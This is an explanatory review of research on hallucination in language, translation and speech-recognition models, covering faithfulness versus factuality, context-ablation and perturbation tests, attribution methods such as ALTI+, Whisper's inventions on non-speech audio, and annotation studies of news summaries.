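# Hallucination in large language models: fabrication, grounded error, and how researchers test whether an output depends on its input

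## What hallucination, faithfulness and input dependence mean

In research on large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, hallucination means fluent text that lacks support, either in the model's source material or in the facts of the world. A hallucinated sentence usually reads as smoothly as a correct one, and its wording doesn't show whether the model garbled something in its source or asserted something that no source contains. A related problem is that a model can give the right answer without using the document the user supplied.

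### Context and memory

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, one token goes onto the end of the text, and the process repeats. The probability of a whole answer is therefore a product, which Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, write out in full. In words:

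p(answer | input) = p(token 1 | input) × p(token 2 | input, token 1) × …

The vertical bar means "given". Anything in the input can shift the probabilities at every later step, and a document pasted into a prompt affects the answer only in this way.

A model can use two kinds of knowledge, which Augenstein (2026), in *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*, calls contextual and parametric. Context is whatever the model receives with the request, such as a document, a recording or an image. Parametric knowledge, or memory for short, is what the model learned in training, stored in its weights, the numbers that determine how it computes. Many products use context to make up for memory that is outdated or incomplete. In retrieval-augmented generation, for instance, a search engine finds relevant passages and the software adds them to the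 prompt. This helps only if the model uses the passages, and Augenstein reports that models often ignore context that conflicts with their memory.

### Four outputs from one clinic note

In an invented example, a nurse writes in a clinic note that a patient received 15 mg of a painkiller, and a doctor asks a model for a short summary of the note. The model might write that the patient received 50 mg. It might give the right dose but add that the patient came in "after a fall", which the note doesn't mention. It might add that the drug can cause drowsiness, which is true but also not in the note. Or it might correctly write "15 mg", but still write "15 mg" after the doctor deletes the note and asks again.

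Faithfulness is agreement between an output and its context. *Pointwise Mutual Information Based Metric and Decoding Strategy for Faithful Generation* (Nandwani, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) gives a strict definition for chatbots that answer from a document, under which a response is faithful if and only if the document and the conversation so far logically entail it. Factuality is agreement between an output and the world. The remark about drowsiness is factual but unfaithful. The two standards can require different answers to the same question. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a document that places the 2024 Summer Olympics on Mars. If a model is asked where the games took place according to the document and answers "Paris", its answer is factual but unfaithful.

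Unfaithful output comes in two kinds, intrinsic and extrinsic. Gumaan (2025), in *Theoretical Foundations and Mitigation of Hallucination in Large Language Models*, defines them by comparing the assertions in the output with those in the input. An intrinsic hallucination, such as "50 mg", is an output assertion that contradicts the input. An extrinsic hallucination, such as "after a fall", is an output assertion that the input neither supports nor contradicts. Authors disagree about harmless additions like the drowsiness remark. Ravichander, Ghela and colleagues (2025), in *HALoGEN*, count true but unsupported facts in a summary as hallucinations, while Nandwani and colleagues call them unfaithful and keep "hallucination" for false or fabricated content. Bang and colleagues measure extrinsic hallucination against the model's training data instead of the input document.

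A fabrication is a specific claim stated as fact without support from the context or from anything the model learned in training. "After a fall" is a fabrication, but the drowsiness remark isn't, because the model could have learned it from any pharmacology text.

A grounded error is a mistake traceable to something in the input. Brunello (2026), in *Hallucinations in Large Language Models*, gives an example in which the context lists the Eiffel Tower's height as "330 metres (1,083 ft)" and the response says the tower is 1,083 metres tall. The response takes its number from the context but attaches the wrong unit. "50 mg" also looks like a grounded error, a slip from one number to a similar one.

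"Grounded error" is a descriptive label, not an established term, and other fields use other names for types of mistakes. *Visual Large Language Models in Radiology* separates fabricated findings from misidentifications, where the model gets the type of scan or the part of the body wrong. Fabricated findings appeared in 74.4% of 2,520 assessments and misidentifications in 4.6%. A Japanese hospital study, *Implementation of an AI-Assisted Workflow for Rehabilitation Discharge Summary Creation*, sorts errors into contextual, fabrication, causality and negation errors. Of 19 errors, 12 were contextual and six were fabrications. Five of the six fabrications were serious enough to affect diagnosis or treatment, compared with five of the 12 contextual errors. The numbers are tiny, but this difference may be a reason for hospitals to count the two types separately.

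### Support and dependence

Calling "50 mg" a misreading is a guess about its cause. If 50 mg is the usual dose of the drug, the number may have come from the model's training data, and the summary would look the same. The labels so far are based on comparing one text with another, which cannot show where the number came from.

Whether the input supports the output is a separate question from whether the output depended on the input. A careful reader can answer the first by comparing the summary with the note. Answering the second requires changing the input and seeing what happens to the output. For example, the note fully supports the correct "15 mg" in the summary. But if the model also writes "15 mg" without the note, perhaps because the drug nearly always comes in that dose, the note may have contributed nothing. If so, the summary is faithful by luck, and the model would still write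 "15 mg" for a patient whose note has 10 mg in it.

*The Map of Misbelief* (2025) similarly objects that the usual distinction between faithfulness and factuality confuses where an error came from with the standard used to judge it.

Context ablation means removing all or part of the context and observing how the output changes. Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark on this method in *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs*. Each question comes with two nearly identical passages, one containing the key information and one lacking it. A model that relies on the passage should answer in the first case and decline to answer in the second. Most of the 39 models they tested erred towards answering. With step-by-step reasoning on, Qwen3.6-27B answered 56.6% of the questions whose passage lacked the key information and wrongly declined 2.1% of those whose passage contained it. With reasoning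 off, the figures were 27.9% and 6.4%. Olmo-3-7B erred towards declining, answering 12.2% of the questions it should have declined and declining 48.4% of those it could have answered.

Some of the answers given without the key information were correct, which Zhang and colleagues call internal knowledge leakage. This is what happens when a model still answers "15 mg" after the note is deleted. An ordinary accuracy score would count such answers as correct.

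### Measuring dependence

Watching whether the answer changes is a coarse test, since an answer can become much less likely without disappearing. A finer test takes a fixed output and compares its probability with and without the context:

difference = log p(output | context, question) − log p(output | question)

Information theorists call this quantity pointwise mutual information, here between the output and the context with the question held fixed. With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat. Zero means the context made no difference to the output's probability, and each additional nat multiplies that probability by about 2.7. Nandwani and colleagues use it to score chatbot replies, and *When Does Translation Require Context?* (2021) applies it to translations, for whole sentences or single words.

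The probabilities below are invented. "By mouth" is another fabrication, since the note is silent on how the patient took the drug.

| Output | Does the note support it? | Probability without the note | Probability with the note | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "15 mg" | Yes | 0.02 | 0.80 | 3.69 nats |
| "50 mg" | No, the note contradicts it | 0.02 | 0.15 | 2.01 nats |
| "by mouth" | No, the note is silent | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.09 nats |
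| "15 mg", for a drug that nearly always comes in that dose | Yes | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.13 nats |

The note makes "15 mg" forty times more probable. It also makes "50 mg" seven and a half times more probable, so the error depends on the note, as we would expect if the model misread it. The note barely changes the probability of "by mouth", which was already likely because patients take most painkillers that way. It also barely changes the probability of the usual dose, although that dose is correct. We therefore cannot use a difference near zero to distinguish an invention from a truth the model would have produced anyway.

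*ConSens* (Vankov, Ivanov and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with real probabilities. The question is what David Baker is known for, and the answer calls him a biochemist and computational biologist. The paper reports each word's perplexity, which for a single word is one divided by its probability. For "biochemist" it is 4,814 with no context. It falls to 264 after a sentence about an American scientist named David Baker who designs proteins, and rises to 234,191 after a sentence about an English footballer of the same name. In nats, the changes in log probability are about +2.90 and −3.88. A negative change means that the word was more probable with no context. The sentence about proteins makes "biochemist" much more probable without containing the word or quite entailing it, so a large positive change does not prove that the context supports the answer.

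The measure is also sensitive to missing details, not only to a change of topic. Vankov and colleagues took 657 questions about biomedical abstracts and deleted the two sentences in each abstract that the question depended on. The average score, on a scale that compresses the difference into a range from −1 to 1, fell from 0.95 to 0.27. However, scores for the cut abstracts varied widely, and some stayed near the top of the scale. The remaining text was sometimes enough to keep the answer probable.

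Bouke (2026), in *Sentence-Level Context Sensitivity as a Training-Free Detector of Unsupported Content*, tested how well dependence works as a stand-in for support, using human annotations of individual sentences in RAGTruth, a collection of model-written summaries and answers. A randomly chosen unsupported sentence showed less dependence than a randomly chosen supported one 74.5% of the time, where chance would give 50%. A language model prompted to judge support directly scored 85.3% but needed far more computation. On another benchmark, made up of short factual answers, the simple difference scored only 60.3%. Bouke's explanation, which fits the last row of the table, is that a model can often produce such answers from memory, so even a supported answer shows little dependence on its passage.

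Bouke's results complicate the "50 mg" row. If contradictions were generally misreadings, they should show high dependence, and a detector that looks for low dependence should miss them. A fuller version of the detector, which also used perplexity and sentence length, caught contradictions and baseless additions about equally well, at 77.7% and 77.0%. One reason may be that a contradiction need not be a misreading. A model that reads the note correctly will give "50 mg" a lower probability with the note than without it. If the probability falls from 0.02 to 0.001, the difference is −3.00 nats, and if the model still outputs "50 mg", it did not get that dose from the digits in the note. The same wrong dose can therefore have a difference of +2 or −3.

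The model that computes the probabilities is often not the model that wrote the text. None of the six models that Bouke used for scoring had generated the answers in the benchmark. This lets an auditor examine a commercial system's output without access to its internals, but the result measures how much the scoring model's probabilities depend on the context. The model that wrote the text may have produced it in a different way. When the probabilities do come from the writing model, developers can also apply the same subtraction during generation, a technique known as context-aware decoding.

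### Confidence is something else

In the table, "by mouth" has a probability of 0.60 with the note, and "50 mg" has 0.15. The note supports neither detail, but a finished summary would state both in the same confident tone, despite their different probabilities. Neither the model's probability for a detail nor the tone of the summary shows that the note supports it.

Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense distinguish the model's token probabilities from the confidence it states when asked ("I am 80% sure") and from behaviour such as hedging or refusing. Confidence is well calibrated if answers given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time, and any of these three can be well calibrated when the others are not. Ordinary users see only the text, not the internal probabilities, which *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (Terranova, Birch and Ross, 2026) found to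 be the best calibrated in multiple-choice tests. The confidence that models state as a number was the worst calibrated.

A model's hedging words do not reliably show how confident it is. In *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, Liu and Cohan (2026) tested whether models use hedges such as "perhaps" consistently, even if they don't use them as people do. For 13 models and 11 datasets, they sampled many answers to each question and measured a sentence's internal confidence as the share of samples that did not contradict it. They then averaged this figure for each hedge and found that the averages changed from task to task. Models seemed to rank their hedges in a fairly steady order, but much of that consistency came from including sentences with no hedge. Without those sentences, the correlation between tasks for one model, Qwen3-32B, dropped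 from 0.88 to 0.27.

Some researchers nonetheless include tone in the definition. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, want to reserve "hallucination" for wrong answers that express no doubt, because these give the reader no cue to check. Only 35% of the 91 papers they audited define the term that way. Under their definition, "I'm not sure, but maybe 50 mg" is an expression of uncertainty, not a hallucination, even though the note contradicts the dose just as plainly.

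## Machine translation and speech recognition: output detached from its source

A translation should convey the content of its source sentence and add nothing, so fluent text on an unrelated subject is a failure. *Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation* (Agarwal, Wong-Fannjiang and colleagues, 2018), a Google paper that later work cites as Lee et al., introduced the term "hallucinations" for translations "completely untethered from the source material". This definition is narrower than those in the previous section. A translation that turns 15 mg into 50 mg contradicts its source but is still based on it, and most of the translation researchers below would call it an error, not a hallucination.

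### The perturbation test

Untethered translations are rare on ordinary text, so Agarwal and colleagues provoked them. Their test relies on BLEU, a standard automatic score for translations. BLEU counts how many of the words and short word sequences in a translation also occur in a comparison text, usually a human translation. It runs from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (a perfect match), though many papers multiply it by 100. The test uses an adjusted version that, according to *Hallucination*, a set of online study notes on the paper, looks only at single words and pairs of words. Even a few shared words therefore lift the score above zero. The procedure has four steps:

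1. Translate a sentence and compare the result with a human translation. Keep the sentence only if the adjusted BLEU score is above 0.09, which removes sentences that the system translates badly anyway.
2. Insert one extra token into the source sentence, for example a common word at the very beginning.
3. Translate the altered sentence.
4. Compare the new translation with the first one. If the adjusted BLEU score is below 0.01, the two have almost no words in common, and the new translation counts as a hallucination.

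In the study, the test produced hallucinations for 73% of German test sentences when the system chose the most probable token at each step, and for 48% when it tracked several candidate translations (beam search). A small Transformer, the design behind today's language models, hallucinated 15% of the time on average. Because the researchers were deliberately searching for failures, these figures show how fragile the systems were, not how often users saw such output.

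In the perturbation test, researchers keep nearly all of the source's meaning and look for output that changes completely, whereas in the context ablation described earlier they remove the source and look for output that stays the same. A collapse in the score shows that the system is unstable, but the test does not establish whether the second translation is unrelated to the source. The two translations could also share no words because the system copied the German sentence or stopped after a word or two. Agarwal and colleagues counted both failures as hallucinations, while Raunak, Menezes and Junczys-Dowmunt (2021), in *The Curious Case of Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation*, left them out of their categories of naturally occurring hallucination.

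Raunak and colleagues also linked the instability to memorisation. They trained ten systems on random subsets of 160,000 German-English sentence pairs and measured how much better the systems translated a sentence when their training data had included it. A large gain indicates that the systems memorised the sentence. They then took the 100 most memorised sentences and 100 others, and added each of 30 common words, one at a time, to the start of every sentence. At least one of these words triggered a hallucination in 51 of the memorised sentences, but in only one of the others. The gap was much smaller, eight against four, when they used the crudest measure of memorisation, whether the output matched the reference exactly. The systems may have stored some sentences whole, so that a single extra word was enough to break the link between a source and its translation.

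### Hallucinations that nobody provoked

Results from altered sentences may not carry over to ordinary use. In *Looking for a Needle in a Haystack*, Guerreiro, Voita and Martins (2022) therefore collected hallucinations that a German-English system produced on clean text similar to its training data. They used ten detection methods to pick out suspicious translations, and professional translators annotated 3,415 of them.

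The annotators distinguished three types of hallucination. An oscillatory hallucination repeats itself, as in "Aporia is the name of aporia, which is the name of aporia." A strongly detached hallucination keeps some link with the source, as when a complaint about the price of bus and underground tickets in Stockholm became a sentence about a hotel in central Stockholm. A fully detached hallucination has no link with the source, as when a German sentence inviting guests to open the windows and enjoy the view became "The staff were very friendly and helpful."

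Guerreiro and colleagues did not count a mistranslated name or date as a hallucination, because it is a failed attempt to translate something in the source. Such a mistake is close to the grounded errors described in the previous section. They also excluded translations that leave out part of the source.

Even in this preselected collection, 2,048 of the 3,415 translations were correct. The original paper counts 294 hallucinations and 1,073 lesser errors. Dale, Voita and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting and Mitigating Hallucinations in Machine Translation*, count 323 and 1,044 in the same data. The totals agree, so the difference comes from 29 borderline translations, probably because annotators could give one translation several labels.

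Older detection methods did badly on this natural material. One rule from earlier work labels a translation a hallucination if it has almost no overlap with the human reference. Applied to 1.3 million translations, it caught two. Another looks for systems that direct most of their attention to the marker at the end of the source sentence, and nearly all the translations it picked out were correct. The best method that needed no human reference was also one of the simplest, the average log-probability of the output:

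score = (1 / number of tokens) × sum of log p(token | source, earlier tokens)

This score measures the system's confidence in its output, and a translation can score low simply because it contains rare words. Unlike the difference in log-probability described earlier, the score does not compare the run with one that lacks the source.

### How ALTI+ measures the source's share

Hallucinations are by definition detached from the source, so measuring how much the source contributed to the output is a more direct approach. The system in these experiments has an encoder, which turns each source token into a vector (a list of numbers), and a decoder, which writes the translation. To write each token, the decoder uses both the source vectors and the words it has already written (the target prefix). A decoder that stops using the source in effect becomes a plain language model, continuing its own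 text with whatever usually comes next.

Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Opening the Black Box of Neural Machine Translation*, developed ALTI+ to divide the credit between the source and the prefix. Inside each layer of the system, the vector for a token is essentially a sum of pieces, each of which comes from one of the tokens feeding into it. ALTI+ gives more credit to pieces that lie close to the total:

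credit = size of total − distance between piece and total

The size of a vector is the sum of the absolute values of its entries, and the distance between two vectors is the size of their difference. The method sets negative credits to zero, then rescales the credits so that they add up to 1.

Suppose the total is (4, 2), made up of a piece (3, 1) from the source and a piece (1, 1) from the prefix. The total has size 6. The source piece is at distance 2 from the total, so its credit is 6 − 2 = 4. The prefix piece is at distance 4, so its credit is 6 − 4 = 2. The source's share in this layer is 4/6, or 67%.

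The prefix vectors in higher layers already contain information from the source, so ALTI+ follows every path through the network. If the next layer takes 20% directly from the source and 80% from prefix vectors whose content is 67% from the source, the source's total share is 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.67, or about 74%. Dale and colleagues computed this share for each token of a translation and averaged the results.

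ALTI+ calculates the source's contribution from the system's internal values during a single translation. Later attribution methods such as ContextCite instead remove sentences from the input and observe the effect. ALTI+ also leaves out the system's final step, which turns the last vector into probabilities for particular words. It can therefore show that the source contributed a great deal to a token, but not that the source made the system more likely to choose that word over another.

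### What a low source contribution detects

Ferrando and colleagues induced hallucinations by inserting an unknown-word token into the target prefix, and ALTI+ measured a sharp drop in the source's contribution. Dale and colleagues tested ALTI+ on the natural hallucinations in the annotated collection. They set each detector's threshold to catch 90% of the hallucinations (90% recall), then measured its precision, the percentage of flagged translations that were hallucinations.

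| Detector | What it uses | Precision, all hallucinations | Precision, fully detached only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence log-probability | The system's confidence | 13.9% | 31.0% |
| ALTI+ | The source's share of the output | 12.5% | 67.4% |
| COMET-QE | A model that predicts translation quality | 14.2% | 6.0% |
| LaBSE | Similarity in meaning between source and output | 25.9% | 70.3% |

ALTI+ was more than twice as precise as log-probability at detecting fully detached hallucinations, but slightly less precise at detecting all hallucinations together. Both methods had low precision on the combined set. Flagging every translation would give a precision of 9.5%, because 323 of the 3,415 translations are hallucinations. To catch 90% of those hallucinations, ALTI+ has to flag about 2,300 translations, a precision of 12.5%.

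Averaging may explain part of the gap, because the mean score can look normal when half of a translation follows the source and half is invented. Scores for strongly detached hallucinations formed two clusters, one near the fully detached cases and the other near ordinary errors.

Source contributions were distributed similarly for ordinary errors and correct translations. A system that mistranslates a name uses the source about as much as one that translates it correctly, so a measure of dependence on the source cannot distinguish them. This makes ALTI+ a poor general error detector, but the result supports the distinction Guerreiro and colleagues drew between errors and hallucinations, since the two differed measurably in their dependence on the source, at least in this system.

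LaBSE, by contrast, uses no information from inside the translation system. It turns sentences in many languages into vectors, so that sentences with similar meanings have similar vectors. LaBSE estimates whether the source supports the output, while ALTI+ estimates whether the output depended on the source. The two were almost equally precise on fully detached hallucinations, which are neither supported by the source nor dependent on it. On the full set, which includes partial cases, LaBSE was about twice as precise.

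These precision figures would be much lower in everyday use, where hallucinations are far rarer than in this collection of suspicious translations. The collection also contains few hallucinations that all ten original detection methods would have missed.

Dale and colleagues then tried to repair bad translations. They had the system produce alternative versions with some of its internal connections randomly switched off, and used a detector to choose the best one. Three annotators judged the results for 200 source sentences, 55% of which had originally been translated with hallucinations. Choosing by ALTI+, COMET-QE or LaBSE cut the number of hallucinations by a factor of 2.5 to 3. The share of correct translations rose from 20% to 49% with ALTI+ and to 56% with LaBSE. The system was therefore able to translate many of the sentences it had first got wrong.

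### When the source contributes but the translation ignores it

In *Understanding and Detecting Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation via Model Introspection*, Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2023) directly tested the low-contribution hypothesis, which holds that the source contributes less to hallucinations than to normal translations. They altered English sentences by misspelling words, capitalising them or inserting a token at the start, and collected 2,200 cases in which the change turned a good Chinese translation into a hallucination. They measured contributions with layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes a fixed amount of credit from the output back through the network to the source and the prefix (the part of the translation already generated). The hypothesis failed, because on average the source contributed slightly more to the hallucinations than to the normal translations.

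In a normal translation, the source words that contribute most change as the system works through the sentence, but in a hallucination the same few words, often those at the beginning, keep contributing from one step to the next. Xu and colleagues call this static source contribution, and they measure it by comparing how credit is distributed over the source words at neighbouring steps. The total contribution from the source can hide this pattern. If the first two words supply a large, constant share of the credit, the total can be high even though the system isn't following what the sentence says.

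A classifier with fewer than 400 parameters, built on these patterns and trained on altered sentences, also detected natural hallucinations. In a test on 831 human-annotated translations, it ranked a random hallucination above a random other translation 91.4% of the time for German-English and 96.5% for English-Chinese. Without the measure of static contribution, the figures fell to 76.6% and 80.0%. Average log-probability did no better than chance, at 37.7% and 49.8%, although Dale and colleagues had found it useful. Xu and colleagues saw low log-probabilities for faithful translations with rare words and high ones for hallucinations made up of common words. Their test texts, EU legislation and TED talks, also differed from the systems' training data, which may have made confidence less informative.

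Xu and colleagues rejected the hypothesis that the source contributes little to the output for hallucinations caused by altered English sentences. Dale and colleagues found low source contributions in natural hallucinations in translations from German, using a different attribution method. Either difference could explain the disagreement. Even so, the results mean that not all hallucinations have a low source contribution, so a normal contribution doesn't guarantee a faithful translation.

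### Translation by large language models

All the systems so far were dedicated translators for one pair of languages. In *Hallucinations in Large Multilingual Translation Models*, Guerreiro, Alves and colleagues (2023) repeated the perturbation test on M2M, a family of translation systems covering 100 languages, and on the March 2023 version of ChatGPT, translating from English into 31 languages. Average hallucination rates were below 0.3% for every system and every group of languages, and ChatGPT produced no hallucinations for the languages with the most training data. The thresholds and sentences differ from those of 2018, so the figures aren't strictly comparable with the earlier 73%, but perturbations were clearly much less likely to make the newer systems hallucinate.

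ChatGPT also sometimes wrote in the wrong language, added text after the translation, or replied that it could not translate an English sentence into Vietnamese. The test counts such a refusal as a hallucination because it shares no words with the correct translation, even though it is plainly about the source. Most of these failures disappeared when the researchers asked again.

Instruction tuning, which trains a language model to follow requests, also seems to reduce hallucination. In *An Empirical Study of Translation Hypothesis Ensembling with Large Language Models* (2023), Alpaca, an instruction-tuned version of LLaMA, hallucinated less under perturbation than LLaMA when translating from English into Czech and Ukrainian. Combining several candidate translations reduced the rate further.

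Natural hallucinations remained common in languages with little training data. In Guerreiro and colleagues' multilingual study, the three M2M models hallucinated in an average of 11% to 15% of translations between English and such languages. A few languages raised these averages, and the median rates were below 3%. More than one in eight of the Tamil hallucinations contained toxic language. The source texts did not support the toxic sentences, which the models had learned from their training data, and the researchers found exact copies in the web data used to build the training set.

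For this part of the study, the researchers used ALTI+, which requires access to a system's internal values, so they had to leave out ChatGPT. Later work on language models has relied more on comparing the output with the source. *Mitigating Hallucinated Translations in Large Language Models with Hallucination-focused Preference Optimization* (2025) has a model translate large amounts of text and then scores each translation with BLASER 2.0-QE, which rates similarity in meaning from 1 to 5. Further training then uses translations with a high enough hallucination score as examples of what the model should avoid.

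*Can LLMs Detect Intrinsic Hallucinations in Paraphrasing and Machine Translation?* (2025) prompts open language models to detect hallucinations, which it defines as any output that the source does not entail. Under this definition, a wrong name or a wrong dose counts. This broader definition makes sense for models that rarely produce text unrelated to the source but can still get a detail wrong. However, the label no longer shows whether a system misread its source or ignored it.

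### Mishearing a word and inventing a sentence

Listening to the recording often shows whether a speech recognition error is grounded or fabricated. A system that transcribes "the sky" as "this guy" has made a grounded error, because the two phrases sound alike. *Hallucinations in Neural Automatic Speech Recognition* (Frieske and Shi, 2024) gives a similar example, in which "millimeter roughly" became "miller made her roughly". In a fabricated example from the same paper, a speaker says "captain lake did not look at all like a london dandy now", and the transcript contains a scene with a girl called Annabel and her aunt Rachel, none of which is in the recording.

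The usual measure of accuracy, the word error rate, treats these cases alike:

word error rate = (substituted + inserted + deleted words) / words in the correct transcript

Frieske and Shi adapted the perturbation test to find speech recognition systems that invent text. They transcribe a recording and keep it if the error rate is low. They then add a short burst of random noise, typically one second long, to the beginning and transcribe it again. If the error rate is now high, they count the new transcript as a hallucination when its meaning is far from that of the correct transcript (a cosine similarity below 0.2) and it is reasonably fluent (a perplexity below 200 under a language model). The similarity check separates inventions from mishearings, and the fluency check excludes strings of meaningless syllables. They chose these thresholds by inspecting their own data, so other recordings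 may need different ones.

They applied the test to systems they had trained on audiobooks, some with deliberately mismatched transcripts. One system's training data included extra recordings, each paired with the wrong transcript. Its average word error rate was 13.9%, not far above the 11.4% of a system trained on clean data. But noise at the start of a recording made it hallucinate more, while hardly affecting the system trained on clean data. Noise spread over the whole recording led to more misrecognized words but not more hallucinations. The test failed on a collection of volunteers' recordings, which already contained so much background noise that adding another second made little difference.

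### What Whisper wrote when nobody spoke

In *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio*, Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2025) tested OpenAI's speech recogniser Whisper on recordings without speech, so any words in the transcript had to be invented. They therefore did not have to judge whether a transcript was related to its recording. The method is close to removing the input altogether, as other researchers have done with questions about images. Whisper produced words for 40.3% of the 301,317 sound files, which included traffic, animals, artificial noise and silence.

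The invented text was repetitive. "Thank you" made up about a quarter of it and "thanks for watching" another tenth. Some transcripts credited a community of volunteer subtitlers. Barański and colleagues attribute these phrases to Whisper's training on video transcripts, where such words often come before or during a silent ending. The recording triggers the phrases, but the model produces them from memory.

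The length of a recording seemed to affect Whisper's output more than the sounds in it. The researchers cut or extended 200 recordings to fixed lengths, and Whisper wrote text for 52.1% of them at one second, 11.6% at ten seconds and 62.3% at thirty. At each length, no more than about 31% of the invented texts matched what Whisper had written for the original recording. "Meow", one of the 15 most common outputs, may be an exception. The study counts it as a hallucination, but it is a fair description of the sound if a cat was audible.

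Real recordings mix speech with pauses and noise. When the researchers added thirty seconds of other sounds to short clips that Whisper had transcribed correctly, they detected hallucinations in 44.5% of the results, compared with 0.3% when they added one second. Silence caused nearly as many hallucinations as noise.

Some of the invented text is more harmful than a stray "thank you". Barański and colleagues cite earlier evidence that Whisper can invent violent or sexual text, and one output in their own experiments was an obscene threat.

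Barański and colleagues tested two remedies on speech with added sounds, for which Whisper's word error rate was 104.8%. (The rate can exceed 100% because invented words count as insertions.) Using a separate program to detect speech and remove everything else reduced the rate to 8.0%. Deleting repetitions and a list of typical invented phrases from the finished transcript reduced it to 17.1%, and combining the two remedies reduced it to 6.5%. The study reports that no hallucinations remained after the deletions, but that result was guaranteed because it detected hallucinations by looking for repetitions and phrases from the same list. The list also has to leave out "thank you", the most common invention, because people really do say it and only the recording can show whether they did.

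## News summaries: contradicting the source and adding to it

Unlike the detached translations in the previous section, a faulty news summary usually stays on the subject of its article but changes a detail or adds one. Summarisation researchers classify changed details as intrinsic hallucinations and added ones as extrinsic, but they still disagree about what to call an addition that happens to be true.

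### What annotators found in 2,500 summaries

In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) asked trained annotators to check one-sentence summaries of BBC articles. The researchers picked 500 articles at random from XSum, a collection of 226,711 news stories, each with a summary by the journalist who wrote it. Annotators checked five summaries of each article, four from neural systems of the time and one from the journalist.

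Three annotators judged each summary. They highlighted any words that the article did not support and labelled them intrinsic or extrinsic, but accepted paraphrases and inferences from the article. One article reported that Zac Goldsmith had won the Conservative nomination for mayor of London and would probably face Labour's Sadiq Khan. A system that called Khan a "former London mayor" produced an intrinsic hallucination, because it misused material from the article. Renaming Goldsmith "Nigel" was an extrinsic hallucination, because the name came from outside the article.

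This older definition of intrinsic hallucination is slightly broader than the one given earlier, which requires a contradiction. Maynez and colleagues also include the description of Goldsmith as a "former London mayoral candidate", which the article does not confirm or contradict.

The table shows percentages of the 500 summaries from each writer. A summary counts as hallucinated only if all three annotators marked at least one word in common, so the figures leave out cases where they disagreed.

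| Writer | Intrinsic | Extrinsic | Either | Hallucinated but true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PTGEN, which can copy words from the article | 19.9% | 63.3% | 75.3% | 2.6% |
| TConvS2S, a convolutional network | 17.7% | 71.5% | 78.5% | 5.4% |
| TranS2S, a Transformer trained only on XSum | 19.1% | 68.1% | 79.3% | 4.6% |
| BertS2S, a Transformer pretrained on general text | 16.9% | 64.1% | 73.1% | 7.8% |
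| Journalists | 7.4% | 73.1% | 76.9% | not checked |

The journalists added unsupported material more often than any of the systems. Their "summaries" are the opening sentences of the articles, which often contain facts that the rest of the story does not repeat. The systems were trained on about 204,000 pairs of an opening sentence and the rest of its article, so they learned to add details too. Journalists usually know that the details they add are true, but the systems produce theirs without that knowledge.

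Maynez and colleagues argued that the problem must extend beyond XSum because longer summaries would be even harder. They may be right, but systems trained on a dataset without XSum's unusual reference sentences could well add less to the source.

The annotators then used Wikipedia and Google to check whether the hallucinated machine summaries were true. Of the summaries with an extrinsic hallucination, about one in ten was true for BertS2S and about one in thirty for PTGEN. A summary counted as true only if everything in it was true, so one that correctly dated the election to 2016 but called the candidate "Zac Goldwin" would fail.

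### Telling true additions from false ones

In *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization* (2021), Cao, Dong and Cheung judged individual names, places, dates and numbers instead of whole summaries. Many extrinsic hallucinations involve these details. According to *Improving Faithfulness in Abstractive Summarization with Contrast Candidate Generation and Selection* (2021), names accounted for 35.9 of the 73.1 percentage points of extrinsic hallucination in the journalists' summaries, and numbers for another 18.2.

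Cao and colleagues labelled 2,838 entities in 800 summaries that BART, a pretrained model, wrote of XSum articles. The article supported 67.7% of the entities. Another 15.5% were true additions, 14.8% were additions that were false or that the annotators could not verify, and 1.9% misused something in the article. Just over half of the additions were true, far more than in the earlier study. BART was a different system, but much of the gap probably comes from counting entities instead of whole summaries, since one wrong name makes a whole summary false.

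To sort the additions automatically, Cao and colleagues compute two probabilities for each entity:

prior = p(entity | rest of the summary)

posterior = p(entity | rest of the summary, article)

The prior and posterior probabilities resemble the two terms in the subtraction described earlier, but each comes from a different model. A general language model computes the prior without the article. A second model, trained to fill gaps in XSum summaries, computes the posterior using the article. The researchers expected the probability of a false entity to hardly change, because the article would provide little evidence for it.

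In one example, an article refers only to "Mr Juncker", and BART writes "European Commission President Jean-Claude Juncker". Given the surname, a model that has learned Juncker's full name should assign "Jean-Claude" a high probability. In another example, BART invents the name "Waverley" for a café. Nothing in the article points to that name, so both probabilities should be low.

The classifier finds the 20 labelled entities with the most similar values and takes a vote. It also uses whether the entity appears in the article. It correctly classified entities as true or false 91.0% of the time. A simpler rule, which rejects an entity if it is missing from the article and the article lowers its probability, was right 84.5% of the time.

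The method relied mainly on the posterior, which is how probable the entity was with the article, and much less on comparing it with the prior. Removing the prior lowered the classifier's F1 score, which balances missed cases against false alarms, only from 81.8 to 80.1, while removing the posterior lowered it to 70.3. When the method had to sort entities into three groups (supported, true addition and false addition), it found only 56% of the false additions. Cao and colleagues had removed the 55 intrinsic cases beforehand, so the experiment does not show how well the method handles misreadings.

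A high posterior can also come from facts the model learned in training. When the researchers trained the second model on a different news collection, it gave many of the true additions very low probabilities, even when given the same article. The XSum version had apparently learned the missing facts from other BBC stories. For the additions to which the XSum version gave a much higher probability than the other version did, the entity appeared an average of 2.19 times in the ten most similar XSum training examples, compared with 0.77 times in the other collection.

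Cao and colleagues also used the classifier to train a summariser, penalising it for entities the classifier labelled false. The share of entities labelled true rose from 82.8% to 90.1%. This evaluation is partly circular, because the same classifier was used to set the penalties and measure the improvement. A separate faithfulness measure improved less, from 34.6 to 37.3.

### Rival definitions

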